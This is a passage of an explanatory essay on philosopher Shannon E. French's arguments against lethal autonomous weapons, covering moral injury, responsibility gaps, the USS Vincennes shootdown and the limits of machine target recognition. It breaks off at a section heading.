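# Shannon E. French on lethal autonomous weapons, moral responsibility and human judgment

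## Who is Shannon French, and what is her position on autonomous weapons?

Shannon E. French is an American philosopher of military ethics. She teaches at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio, and wrote *The Code of the Warrior*, a study of the values of warrior cultures past and present. Since at least 2018 she has also lectured and written on artificial intelligence in war. She holds that software may inform soldiers, but that people must make the decision to kill. She is therefore a critic of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

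Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines react faster than people and might break the laws of war less often because they feel no fear or anger. Many critics of these weapons are lawyers or engineers. French came to the subject through teaching officers, and much of her case concerns how killing, or handing the killing over to machines, affects soldiers.

### Career

French earned her doctorate at Brown University in 1997 with a dissertation on motivating ethical behavior. The same year she joined the US Naval Academy in Annapolis, where she taught future officers for eleven years. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2021), her courses included Moral Reasoning for Naval Leaders, Knowing Your Enemy and one on the code of the warrior. Her last position at the Academy was associate chair of the division of Leadership, Ethics, and Law.

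In 2008 she moved to Case Western Reserve University. She directed its Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence for 17 years and chose to step down at the end of 2025, according to her faculty page, *Shannon French*. She remains a professor of philosophy and law and directs a master's program in military ethics that the university calls the first in the United States. Its students include US Army chaplains.

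French advises two research organizations that serve the US government, the Institute for Defense Analyses and the RAND Corporation, on ethical, legal and social issues. She has also been a lead or primary researcher on projects funded by the Office of Naval Research and by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. From 2020 to 2022 she took part in "Warring with Machines", a Peace Research Institute Oslo project on military AI and virtue ethics.

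These ties might soften her criticism. French's book chapter *War and Technology* (2022) offers a little evidence on both sides. She welcomes DARPA's stricter ethical reviews of its projects, a kind of work she does herself, but she also objects to a type of targeting aid that researchers are exploring with DARPA money.

### The Code of the Warrior and moral injury

*The Code of the Warrior* first appeared in 2003, with a revised edition in 2017 and a third in 2025. In it, French argues that restraint in killing protects the fighter's own character as well as the potential victim. A soldier who shoots an armed enemy in battle and a soldier who shoots a prisoner have both taken a life, but the second has also done something that may be very hard to live with. A code draws the line between the two acts before the fighting starts, when people can still think clearly. French has returned to the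 theme in later papers, including one from 2004 on minimizing the moral damage of war and one from 2009 on the duty of officers to preserve the humanity of their troops.

Moral injury is lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Troops can suffer it without committing a crime. French writes that it can happen when they hit the wrong target or when an estimate of the harm to bystanders turns out to be wrong. She thinks that deliberate war crimes against civilians are rare and that tragic mistakes, including fire on one's own side, are more common.

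French examines whether letting a machine make a terrible choice could spare people the moral burden of it. Her example is battlefield triage, the sorting of wounded soldiers for treatment, in which the machine does not kill anyone. She draws on Sara Gaines, who says medics have two loyalties. As care providers they are supposed to treat a casualty, but as soldiers they may be ordered to leave that casualty untreated. A medic who obeys can suffer a moral injury, and a medic who no longer trusts their own judgment makes the next decision more slowly, which delays treatment for the wounded.

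In theory, an algorithm could make the choice for the medic, but French shares Gaines's doubt that this would work. A medic who disagreed with the machine would still feel the conflict, and might wonder for years whether to have overridden it. Survivors often feel guilty even when they had no other option, so the machine could remove the decision without removing the guilt. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture, since French offers no data on medics who have worked with such a system. Still, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who promises that autonomous weapons will spare soldiers' consciences.

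Her second worry is that leaving decisions to machines may weaken soldiers' character. In *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (2022), French and Lisa Lindsay point out that many armed forces, including all branches of the US military, teach ethics largely through virtues such as courage, integrity and discipline. On this view, which goes back to Aristotle, people acquire virtues by practicing them. Soldiers who mostly watch a machine decide get little practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls the resulting loss of ethical judgment moral deskilling. French and Lindsay regard it as a loss to the soldiers as well as to the army, because good habits stay with people after they leave the service. This objection would still apply to a machine that chose its targets well. Such a machine might even make the problem worse, since people would have less reason to step in.

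### What the terms mean

A recent attack shows what an autonomous weapon is. On 6 July 2026 a group of Russian drones flew toward the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. As Moffett recounts in *Faster, not wiser* (2026), AI algorithms guided the drones to their target, and their operators had no control over them. Developers had trained the software to search for fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone went off course and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing a 19-year-old woman and two men aged 41 and 48. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, though civilians were not the drones' intended target.

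A decision-support system, by contrast, informs or advises people who decide on the use of force, and does not itself fire. The best-known current example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps staff sift intelligence and find targets. The United States used it in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, or over 340 a day. Critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and needless civilian deaths. That criticism concerns the people who use the software as much as the software itself, so it could not apply in the same form to a weapon that fires without them.

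With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. The cruiser USS Vincennes had this arrangement in July 1988, when its Aegis radar system was in a semi-automatic mode, but human approval did not prevent a disaster. In French and Lindsay's account, the system misidentified an Iranian passenger jet as an F-14 fighter. The jet was broadcasting civilian signals, but nobody in the command crew of eighteen disputed the computer's identification. They authorized the shot, and all 290 people on board died.

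The rule of distinction, also called discrimination, requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. French calls it the central tenet of the rules for conduct in war, and she uses a story from Somalia in 1992 to show how hard it can be to follow. A US Marine colonel, Michael Campbell, had orders to destroy three enemy tanks on the edge of a poor civilian community. As his unit came into range, the turrets turned toward it. His subordinates urgently asked for permission to fire first, and his superiors were shouting over the radio for an attack. Campbell refused. Then the hatches opened and Somali children climbed out. The crews had abandoned the tanks during the night, and the children had been playing in them.

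French suggests that the officer may have held fire out of instinct, or because the turrets moved in a slightly odd way. She asks how much harder it would have been to hold fire if an AI targeting system had firmly labeled the tanks as urgent targets. The story is limited evidence, because nobody can count the officers who hesitated at the wrong moment and lost their troops. It does show that an object can look like a lawful target by every obvious sign and still have children inside.

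Proportionality applies after distinction, when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. The expected harm to those civilians must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A commander may not flatten an occupied apartment block to destroy one parked army truck. If the block stands next to the enemy's main ammunition store, the judgment is much harder, and no formula settles it. French says little about proportionality in her own words. In *War and Technology* she relies on the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who holds that the rule requires human judgment. Distinction and proportionality both bind states under international humanitarian law. According to Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), it is unresolved how armed forces can uphold them when they use algorithms in targeting.

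### Her position

French accepts some uses of AI in the armed forces. She and Lindsay assume that it will become widespread in military decision-making, and they ask how to use it well. In their view, it may collect and sort information, point out what a frightened soldier has missed, and remind troops of the rules of engagement, but it may not make decisions or push the people who make them toward a single answer. They therefore propose that it act as an "option generator" that always offers several courses of action.

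French ends *War and Technology* by insisting that "we have to keep the human in the loop" in decisions to kill. Harm to soldiers is only one of her reasons. She also thinks a machine cannot bear responsibility for a death, so there may be nobody to hold to account. And she doubts that software can reliably tell a fighter from a civilian amid the confusion and deception of war.

Her line between acceptable and unacceptable systems is less sharp than the slogan suggests. The chapter first deals with systems that have no "executive function", meaning that humans can override their targeting decisions, and then with LAWS, whose decisions are "entirely synthetic in agency". But some weapons fall between these descriptions. For example, a system might fire by itself unless a supervisor stops it within a few seconds. A human can override it but doesn't have to approve the shot. Her closing demand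 for a human in the loop would seem to rule this weapon out, since that person has to approve the shot first, but her earlier distinction does not settle the matter. This gap matters because speed is one of the main reasons for wanting such weapons.

Neither of French's 2022 chapters calls for an international ban on autonomous weapons, and no title among the publications on her faculty page concerns one. She quotes Sharkey, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, with approval, but on what machines can perceive rather than on treaties. Her advice is for the people who design, buy and use military technology. This evidence doesn't show whether she supports or opposes a ban.

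### The public record

Most of what French has published on the subject is in the two chapters of 2022, which overlap. *War and Technology* reuses passages from the chapter she wrote with Lindsay, including the discussion of Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who believes that machines could behave better than soldiers. Most of *War and Technology* is about systems that do not fire, such as those for medical triage, supply, route planning and identifying threats. The last part is about autonomous weapons, and much of it is long quotations from Sharkey, Vallor and the political theorist Elke Schwarz. French endorses what she quotes, but her own argument against LAWS takes up only a few pages.

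The ideas also predate their publication. In May 2018 French gave a talk called "Code of the Robot" at a military ethics conference in Toledo, Spain, and that October she lectured on AI and autonomous weapons at Mercyhurst University in Pennsylvania. In December 2019 she spoke to Marine Corps officers at Quantico about reconciling a warrior's code with automated systems. Several web references in the chapter with Lindsay list access dates of May 2020. These dates matter for her technical claims, since a statement about what software can recognize may be out of date within a year or two, but not for her claims about who can bear guilt, which do not depend on the state of the technology.

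Her interviews add less. Case Western Reserve University lists two from 2021 on AI, one in March on the human choices behind AI at war and one in June on biased data and "killer robots". In February 2023 she appeared on the public radio program *On Shifting Ground*. The summary in the university's *Philosophy's Shannon French outlines accountability in age of remote warfare* (2023) mentions accountability and civilian oversight of the military. But remote warfare is a related but different subject, because a drone pilot far from the battlefield still decides when to shoot.

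French's best-known recent remark concerns Detachment 201, a unit the Army set up in June 2025 to bring senior technology executives into the Army Reserve as part-time advisers. Its first four members came from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and the Army made them lieutenant colonels. In July 2025, French told USA Today that the shift came less from the needs of the military than from "the tremendous AI hype that's been produced by those very companies". Case Western Reserve University's *Tech execs join the Army. Critics say it's an ethical minefield* also includes the remark.

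She had made the complaint before. In 2022 she warned that "sales pitches" lead people to expect more of AI than it can do, and that soldiers who believe them will trust the machine too readily. She had also attacked the Pentagon for treating every advance as an urgent upgrade, arguing that the first side to field a new weapon often gains nothing by it. She and Lindsay cited the submarine of the American Revolution, which failed, and Germany's jet fighters, the first in the Second World War, which did not save it from defeat. But the 2025 remark concerns the Army's motives for buying AI, so one can accept it and still think that some of the systems work.

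That September, French spoke on Mexico's Imagen Radio about the ethics of emerging technologies and her course on military AI. She has also lectured on codes and accountability in the AI era at the Pakistan Navy War College, where she held a discussion with officers from Pakistan and 15 other predominantly Muslim countries. According to Case Western Reserve University's *CWRU's Shannon French speaks to Pakistan Navy War College*, the officers asked about recent accusations of war crimes and the use of autonomous weapons.

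The war on Iran and the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, both in 2026, bear directly on French's subject. On 28 February, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed at least 168 people by Iran's count, most of them schoolchildren. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) describes how the strike sharpened existing concerns about AI-supported targeting. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, including in fully autonomous weapons. French does not appear to have commented publicly on either event. Her detailed argument still dates from 2022, so readers can only infer her view of Minab from that.

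## Who is morally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills?

French's claim that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a death belongs to an older debate about responsibility gaps, which arise when a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be blamed for it. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known argument that autonomous weapons create such a gap.

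### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines a combat aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft's orders were clear. The machine has a reason for the attack, perhaps a calculation that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should charge instead.

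He thinks the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the armed forces that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever deploys it accepts the risk. A system that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

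Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land in the wrong place and answers for that risk. Sparrow accepts this for weapons that are merely unreliable, but an autonomous weapon is supposed to choose its own targets. The more it does so, the less the officer controls who dies, until at some point it becomes unfair to punish the officer.

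The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Holding someone responsible implies that punishment is possible, and Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could lock up or destroy a robot, but this would count as punishment only if people took the robot's suffering seriously enough to feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose.

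Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to be blamed for what they do. He expects autonomous weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow argues that nobody can fight justly with a weapon of this kind. He holds that the least we owe an enemy is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes without culprits. Sparrow admits that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make this typical.

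Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than it may seem to, because a weapon can select and attack targets by itself and still have far less autonomy than the kind that worries him. He says that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. By that standard, there was probably no responsibility gap in the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026. The drones were searching for what their developers had trained them to find, and whoever sent them toward a city can be held responsible for the result.

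### French and Lindsay's argument

French and Lindsay begin their chapter's section on responsibility with a practical demand that armed forces know, before they adopt a system, how they will assign fault when something goes wrong. The section does not mention Sparrow, and its argument does not require a machine with reasons of its own.

French and Lindsay then imagine an AI system that everyone assumes is following the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It offers troops only one target, and innocent people die. Investigators could blame the manufacturer, the programmers, the technician on the ground or many others. Perhaps no one truly answers for the deaths. The problem grows as human oversight shrinks and the machine gains influence over the decision.

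This makes responsibility a matter of degree, and the difficulty can arise even with software that does not fire weapons. Sparrow noticed this too. A fighter pilot may shoot at an icon that a computer has marked as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the computer's classification.

One option is to make the machine legally liable. Patrick Lin and two co-authors suggested in a 2008 report for the Office of Naval Research that there might be a case for treating robots with more autonomy as culpable legal agents. They discussed "quasi-agents", a category that usually includes children and people with mental disabilities, whom the law regards as having diminished responsibility. French and Lindsay see no benefit in this, because punishing a robot would not make anyone feel safer, while finding and correcting the cause of the harm would.

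They conclude that armed forces should keep AI out of any decision-making role. Nobody then has to ask whether the machine is guilty. The people in charge remain culpable, which gives them a reason to watch the system closely and not to treat its output as final.

The final step is the weakest. French and Lindsay reason that if the machine cannot be legally responsible, the humans in charge will be. But the same reasoning seems to apply to an autonomous weapon. Since the machine cannot be guilty, the people who deployed it are, and there is no responsibility gap. To avoid this conclusion, French and Lindsay need a further premise, that a person is fully responsible for a killing only if they decided on that killing, and not just on releasing a weapon that might carry it out. Many people would find this premise plausible, but French and Lindsay do not defend it, and their critics deny it.

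### The moral vacuum

French and Lindsay end their section with a passage from Elke Schwarz about the "moral vacuum" that arises when no one is responsible for a harm because a technical process has determined that the harm is permissible. Unlike a responsibility gap, which shows up when people look for a culprit after a wrongful death, a moral vacuum can exist before anyone has died, if the staff see that the software has cleared a strike and no longer feel they have to justify it themselves.

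The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) gives an example that fits Schwarz's idea of a moral vacuum, though he does not use the term. He writes that the Israeli military seems to have used AI targeting systems in Gaza with a crude numerical version of the proportionality rule, which accepted extreme risk to tens of civilians for a single target. An officer who sees that a strike falls within the limit may feel there is nothing left to decide. But whoever chose the limit is responsible for it. The idea of a moral vacuum may therefore be more useful for explaining why people feel innocent than for judging whether they are.

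Schwarz (2026) returned to the subject in September in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, arguing that years of scholarship have not bridged the responsibility gap in a way that takes ethics seriously. Most effort now goes into legal compliance and "responsible AI" policies, which she considers important but too narrow, since not everything lawful is ethical. She writes that responsibility is a relation between persons. The word comes from the Latin for pledging something in return, and being responsible means answering to other people and seeing those affected by force as humans rather than data points.

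If Schwarz is right, an army cannot close the gap merely by naming an officer to take the blame. This supports French's view that responsibility requires a person who actually faces the decision. That standard is so demanding that an artillery crew firing at map coordinates hardly meets it, so it also counts against much modern warfare that involves no AI.

### The USS Vincennes

French and Lindsay's main case is the USS Vincennes. In their telling, the crew trusted the Aegis system when it misidentified an Iranian airliner as an F-14. French and Lindsay think responsibility can reasonably fall on the crew because a human had to authorize the shot, although the system had a significant influence.

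The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) gives a different account of the error. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team interviewed the crew and used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what their consoles had displayed. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. Aegis correctly tracked the airliner, which was climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor.

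A crew member labeled the airliner an F-14. He had selected it on his screen as it took off, but the device that read identification codes did not automatically adjust its range to follow the plane. The device kept receiving signals from near the airport and picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. He attributed the code to the airliner.

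Another crew member then reported that the plane was descending toward the ship, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that he was so sure of an attack that he unconsciously made the data fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's adviser on air threats passed the report on without checking the display in front of him. Captain Will Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

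Fogarty concluded that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Crowe also noted that one officer had suggested the plane might be commercial, so French and Lindsay are not quite right that nobody disagreed.

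By their account, the example fails because the machine had sound data and people misread it. More trust in the computer might have saved 290 lives, which supports the case for autonomous weapons.

The Navy had an interest in this conclusion. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, and the head of an Aegis program office led some of the specialists who analyzed the tapes. But information from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also indicated that the airliner was climbing, so this finding does not depend on the Aegis engineers alone.

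*The Fog of War*, a later account from Naval History and Heritage Command, places more of the blame on the machine. It describes how the Aegis computer switched the airliner to a new track number and gave the old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending, which was true of the jet but not of the airliner. Fogarty had ruled out a similar but slightly different fault, in which two aircraft share one number on the data link. If the later account is correct, the software helped to mislead a crew that was already expecting an attack.

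It also contains a better example for French and Lindsay than the one they chose. Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had correctly judged that the plane was a civilian airliner. He did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed its Aegis radar gave it a better picture than he had. This looks like automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment, and it kept Carlson's judgment from reaching the captain of the Vincennes.

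The aftermath complicates the claim that keeping people in the decision keeps them accountable. Investigators could reconstruct the operators' console actions and the main mistakes, yet Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, issued a non-punitive letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser. Crowe advised against the letter, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Los Angeles Times summarized the outcome in its headline, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

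French could reply that being answerable is different from being guilty. She does not make this argument about the Vincennes, but it fits her position. Rogers had to explain why he turned the firing key, and others could examine his reasons. Anyone who thinks the Pentagon was too lenient can still point to the person who made the decision. An autonomous weapon might leave a perfect record of its calculations but nobody to question about the decision. This defense is reasonable, but it is weaker than the chapter's claim because it shows only that a human in the loop makes accountability possible. In 1988 the Pentagon chose not to hold Rogers accountable.

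### Are commanders already responsible?

Many critics think Sparrow excuses commanders too easily. One is Hunter Cantrell (2021), whose thesis, *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, appeared in the *International Journal of Ethical Leadership* when French was its editor. Cantrell thinks the usual arguments for a ban justify only regulation.

Cantrell agrees that programmers are to blame only for negligence, but commanders answer for what their subordinates do, even when they cannot control it directly. After the Second World War, the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita argued that he could not have known about or prevented all the atrocities of his widely scattered troops. The court replied that a commander has a duty to take appropriate measures within his power to prevent such crimes. Cantrell points out that human soldiers are unpredictable too, and that nobody thinks this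 excuses their commanders.

Kevin Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, reaches a similar conclusion from a crime in Iraq. Private Steven Green and other soldiers raped and murdered a 14-year-old girl, and Green killed her parents and her six-year-old sister. He had told a psychiatrist and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Green was guilty, but Schieman also blames the superiors who kept him on duty. He likewise blames a commander who sends out a machine that cannot kill discriminately for the result. Schieman sees no responsibility gap, but he thinks autonomous weapons would place a heavier burden of foresight on commanders.

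This is a reconstruction, but French could answer that these precedents all involve human subordinates who were guilty themselves, and that the superior's blame was added to theirs. If a machine takes Green's place, the superiors keep their share, but the killer's share belongs to nobody. Cantrell leaves room for this reply, because he calls commanders "at least partially" responsible and sets aside the question of how much. He also accepts that if a commander took all possible care and an atrocity still happened, nobody should take the blame.

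Schieman would answer that an autonomous weapon is a tool, and a tool bears no moral responsibility. Nobody blames a bomb with a faulty fin. This view seems right for weapons whose behavior a careful commander can foresee, which probably includes most of those in use today. It is less convincing for a weapon that could act in ways no careful commander would expect.

The law has a similar limit. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that a system acting at machine speed may give its commander no warning before the harm occurs. States in the UN talks on conventional weapons have affirmed that autonomous weapons must operate within a responsible chain of human command, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). That principle assigns responsibility to commanders, but it does not help them foresee what the weapon will do. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has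 proposed "war torts", which would make the state responsible instead of an individual. Victims might gain from this, but French wants a person who made the decision and has to live with it, and war torts would not provide one.

Cantrell also argues that an army could punish a machine, because punishment need not involve suffering. It could consist of retraining the weapon or signaling to other weapons that an act was unacceptable. French and Lindsay would agree that someone should correct the fault, but they would call this a repair. That seems the better word, since correcting the fault gives the victims' relatives nobody to hold to account.

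The other half of Cantrell's critique concerns human agency. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argues that a person can always decide not to shoot, even at a lawful target, and that killing by machine removes this chance of mercy. Cantrell replies that designers could program weapons to capture enemies by default and kill only under certain conditions. He adds that human armies have a poor record of mercy. His proposal might well save lives, but it does not answer Leveringhaus's point about choice, because a machine that spares someone by following a rule has not chosen to spare them.

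### Shared responsibility

Miller rejects the assumption that blame must fall on one person. In his example of a drone strike, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the video and confirm the report, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They act together toward a common end. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death.

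By this reasoning, the manufacturer, the coder and the technician in French and Lindsay's example may each bear some guilt, even though there are many suspects. Miller holds that politicians and commanders are morally responsible if they deploy a weapon that they know, or should know, to be dangerously unpredictable, and that designers, manufacturers and operators share this responsibility if they knew. Where responsibilities are unclear, institutions can redefine people's roles and assign duties in advance, so that it is clear afterward who failed. Miller concludes that there is arguably no gap in moral responsibility, although there may be one in legal responsibility.

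This is the strongest objection to French, because her argument moves from "it would be hard to assign blame" to "perhaps no one is accountable", and Miller shows how an institution could prevent that. A defender of French can reply using Miller's own premises. He denies that machines can take part in joint action, since they have no moral ends and cannot share one. If software replaces the analysts, then no one is responsible any longer for the finding that the man is burying a bomb. Someone has to take responsibility for it, and they can do so honestly only if they have the time and knowledge to check it.

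There may also be more than one responsibility gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish between having nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain why it happened, and nobody in a position to prevent it. Assigning duties in advance helps most with blame and prevention. If nobody can explain why the machine selected its target, it does less for the relatives, who Sparrow says are owed the reasons for a death.

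In practice, Miller's position is close to French's. He would prohibit weapons that no human can override after activation. He would allow some weapons to fire by themselves under supervision in restricted conditions. French's position on these weapons is unclear.

### The human as scapegoat

French wants a person to remain culpable. The researcher Madeleine Elish has described how this can go wrong when the human closest to a system, usually the operator, takes the blame for a failure that the wider system produced. She calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* notes that the danger is especially great when a rule requires human approval but the approval is only a rubber stamp.

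This is a serious problem for French and Lindsay. They say their arrangement puts the onus on humans to watch the system closely, but an operator with a few seconds and one recommended target can barely monitor it. If the target is a school, the operator will have approved the strike, and the people who bought the software or set the pace of the attacks may escape blame.

The Vincennes case fits Elish's description only in part. Time reported that the leaked findings blamed the crew and spared Aegis, but officially the crew escaped blame as well. Crowe also recommended changes to the displays, which suggests a design problem as well as human error. The large screens the captain used could not show a plane's altitude in real time, and Crowe thought commanders needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest.

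French could say that approving a machine's only suggestion is not the kind of decision she has in mind. She and Lindsay warn about a system that offers "only one targeting option", and they propose software that offers several. But she does not go on to conclude in that section that, if the approval is a formality, most of the blame should go to those who made it one. Adding that conclusion would make her view fairer to operators. It would also mean that having a human approve each strike is not enough to show who is responsible for it.

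## Could a machine judge who may be killed?

Even if no machine can bear responsibility for a death, a machine that chose targets better than soldiers do might save lives. French doubts that anyone can build one. Some of her reasons concern what software can recognize, and advances in AI have made several of these outdated. Her other reasons would apply even if software could recognize everything in front of it, because knowing that a man has a rifle is not enough to determine whether it is permissible to kill him.

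### Patterns and kinds

A small child who has seen only cartoon turtles in picture books can recognize a live one at the zoo. French, who takes the example from Berenice Boutin of the Asser Institute, wrote in 2022 that AI systems could not do this. People sort the world into kinds of thing, although philosophers disagree about how they do it and whether the kinds really exist. A trained classifier instead relies on patterns in its data, which may have nothing to do with what makes an animal a turtle. Students at MIT exploited this by altering the surface of a model turtle so that Google's image software classified it as a rifle.

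Her main evidence is an experiment by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, reported in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photos, it classified the animal as a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the photo, whatever the animal looked like.

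The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight answers were right, and the two wrong ones were for a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. Ten of the students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the researchers showed them which parts of each picture had produced the answer, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned snow.

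French says that far too many of the students trusted the classifier at first. Ten out of 27 is a lot for people with their training, though most were already suspicious after ten pictures. The experiment shows that a classifier can be right for a bad reason, but it cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers built this one to fail. A targeting system might learn on a test range that vehicles under netting are military, and then fail in a district where farmers cover their tractors. The experiment also demonstrates a partial remedy, since most of the students who had trusted the classifier stopped once they saw what it relied on.

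### What has changed since 2022

French's claims about image recognition are out of date. Her claim about turtles was already doubtful when her chapter came out. By then OpenAI had published CLIP (2021), a model trained on 400 million captioned images, which correctly named about 89 percent of the objects in a test collection of drawings, cartoons, sculptures and similar renditions. French also quotes Noel Sharkey's 2008 remark that face recognition did not work on moving people, which is no longer true.

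French also wrote that artificial general intelligence was nowhere near, and that AI would not live up to its sales pitches for decades, if ever. General-purpose models now do long, expert-level work in software, mathematics and science, so her case should not rest on that forecast.

Her claim that machines do not grasp kinds is harder to assess. She admits that nobody fully understands how people grasp them, which makes it difficult to show that a machine does something essentially different. When a system chooses targets, it matters more whether it still identifies them correctly in conditions that were absent from its training. An army can partly test that, but it cannot test in advance for every trick an enemy will invent. French expects enemies to learn a new system's weaknesses after its first or second use. People fall for tricks as well, but a trick that fools one copy of a program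 may fool every copy until someone updates it.

### Weapons and hostile intent

Even if its software had perfect vision, an army would still have to decide what the software should look for. Looking for weapons would fail partly because, as French points out, homemade bombs have no standard shape. It would also fail, though she does not give this reason, because a shepherd may carry a rifle and a man directing mortar fire may carry only a phone.

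Looking for hostile intent might be worse. French cites a US airport program that tried to identify dangerous passengers by their behavior. The psychologist Phil Rubin told Congress that some of the supposed science behind such methods was "snake oil". Behavior is even harder to read across cultures and among frightened people. More data may not solve this, because developers need examples in which the person's intent is known, and after a strike there may be nobody to establish it.

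Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, gives a similar warning in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). He writes that a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground.

French does not distinguish between environments in this way, and her case would be stronger if she did. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* objects that critics treat recognition as a single ability that machines either have or lack. Britain's Brimstone missile only has to tell tanks from passenger cars within a limited area, whereas an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would have to do far more. On this view, research has to settle what machines can recognize, and philosophers cannot rule out success in advance. That seems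 right about recognition, but it leaves open what an army should do when the answer is uncertain.

### The 59 percent example

French takes her best example from Daniel Eichler and Ronald Thompson's 2020 article "59 Percent Likely Hostile". An application alerts a soldier that three adult men are one kilometer away and approaching. It estimates a 59 percent chance that they are hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. The soldier can investigate further, pass the information to a drone or arrange a strike.

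If the figure holds for each man, the expected number who are not hostile is 3 × 0.41, or about 1.2. If the men's intentions are also independent, the chance that all three are hostile is 0.59³, or about 21 percent, so a strike that killed them all would have about a 79 percent chance of killing at least one man who was not hostile. But three men walking together may well share a purpose. In the extreme case, either all of them are hostile or none are, and the strike would have a 41 percent chance of killing three men who were not hostile.

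The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has not ratified it, but the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. The Protocol does not specify how much doubt is enough, but a 41 percent chance of error is surely doubt in the ordinary sense, so the score alone cannot justify a strike. A "hostile" person is also not necessarily a combatant, because he may hate the soldiers and take no part in the fighting.

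Eichler and Thompson worry that a soldier will treat a 59 percent likelihood that the men are hostile as a yes, and they want to train troops in statistics and algorithms. French thinks this misses the point, because software should not label the men as hostile at all, even with a percentage attached. In her view, it may report where the men are, what they are doing and what they look like, so that soldiers can reach their own conclusion.

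She does not fully explain why, but her chapter suggests two reasons. A soldier with binoculars may be able to check a report that the men are carrying something long, but cannot easily check a score whose origin is hidden. The label also gives soldiers an answer they are supposed to reach themselves, which invites automation bias.

Her line is hard to maintain, however. "Adult male" and "carrying a rifle" are already labels applied by the software. Leaving out the score can also hide the uncertainty. A soldier who reads only that three men are approaching from a village known for ambushes may feel more than 59 percent sure. French wants software that nudges troops toward assuming that someone is a noncombatant, yet she objects to labeling people as "not a threat".

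A one-sided rule might serve French better. Software could warn that people may be civilians but never mark them as hostile. This would fit the legal presumption of civilian status, but it would put soldiers at some risk if they held fire because of a mistaken warning.

### Which mistakes matter

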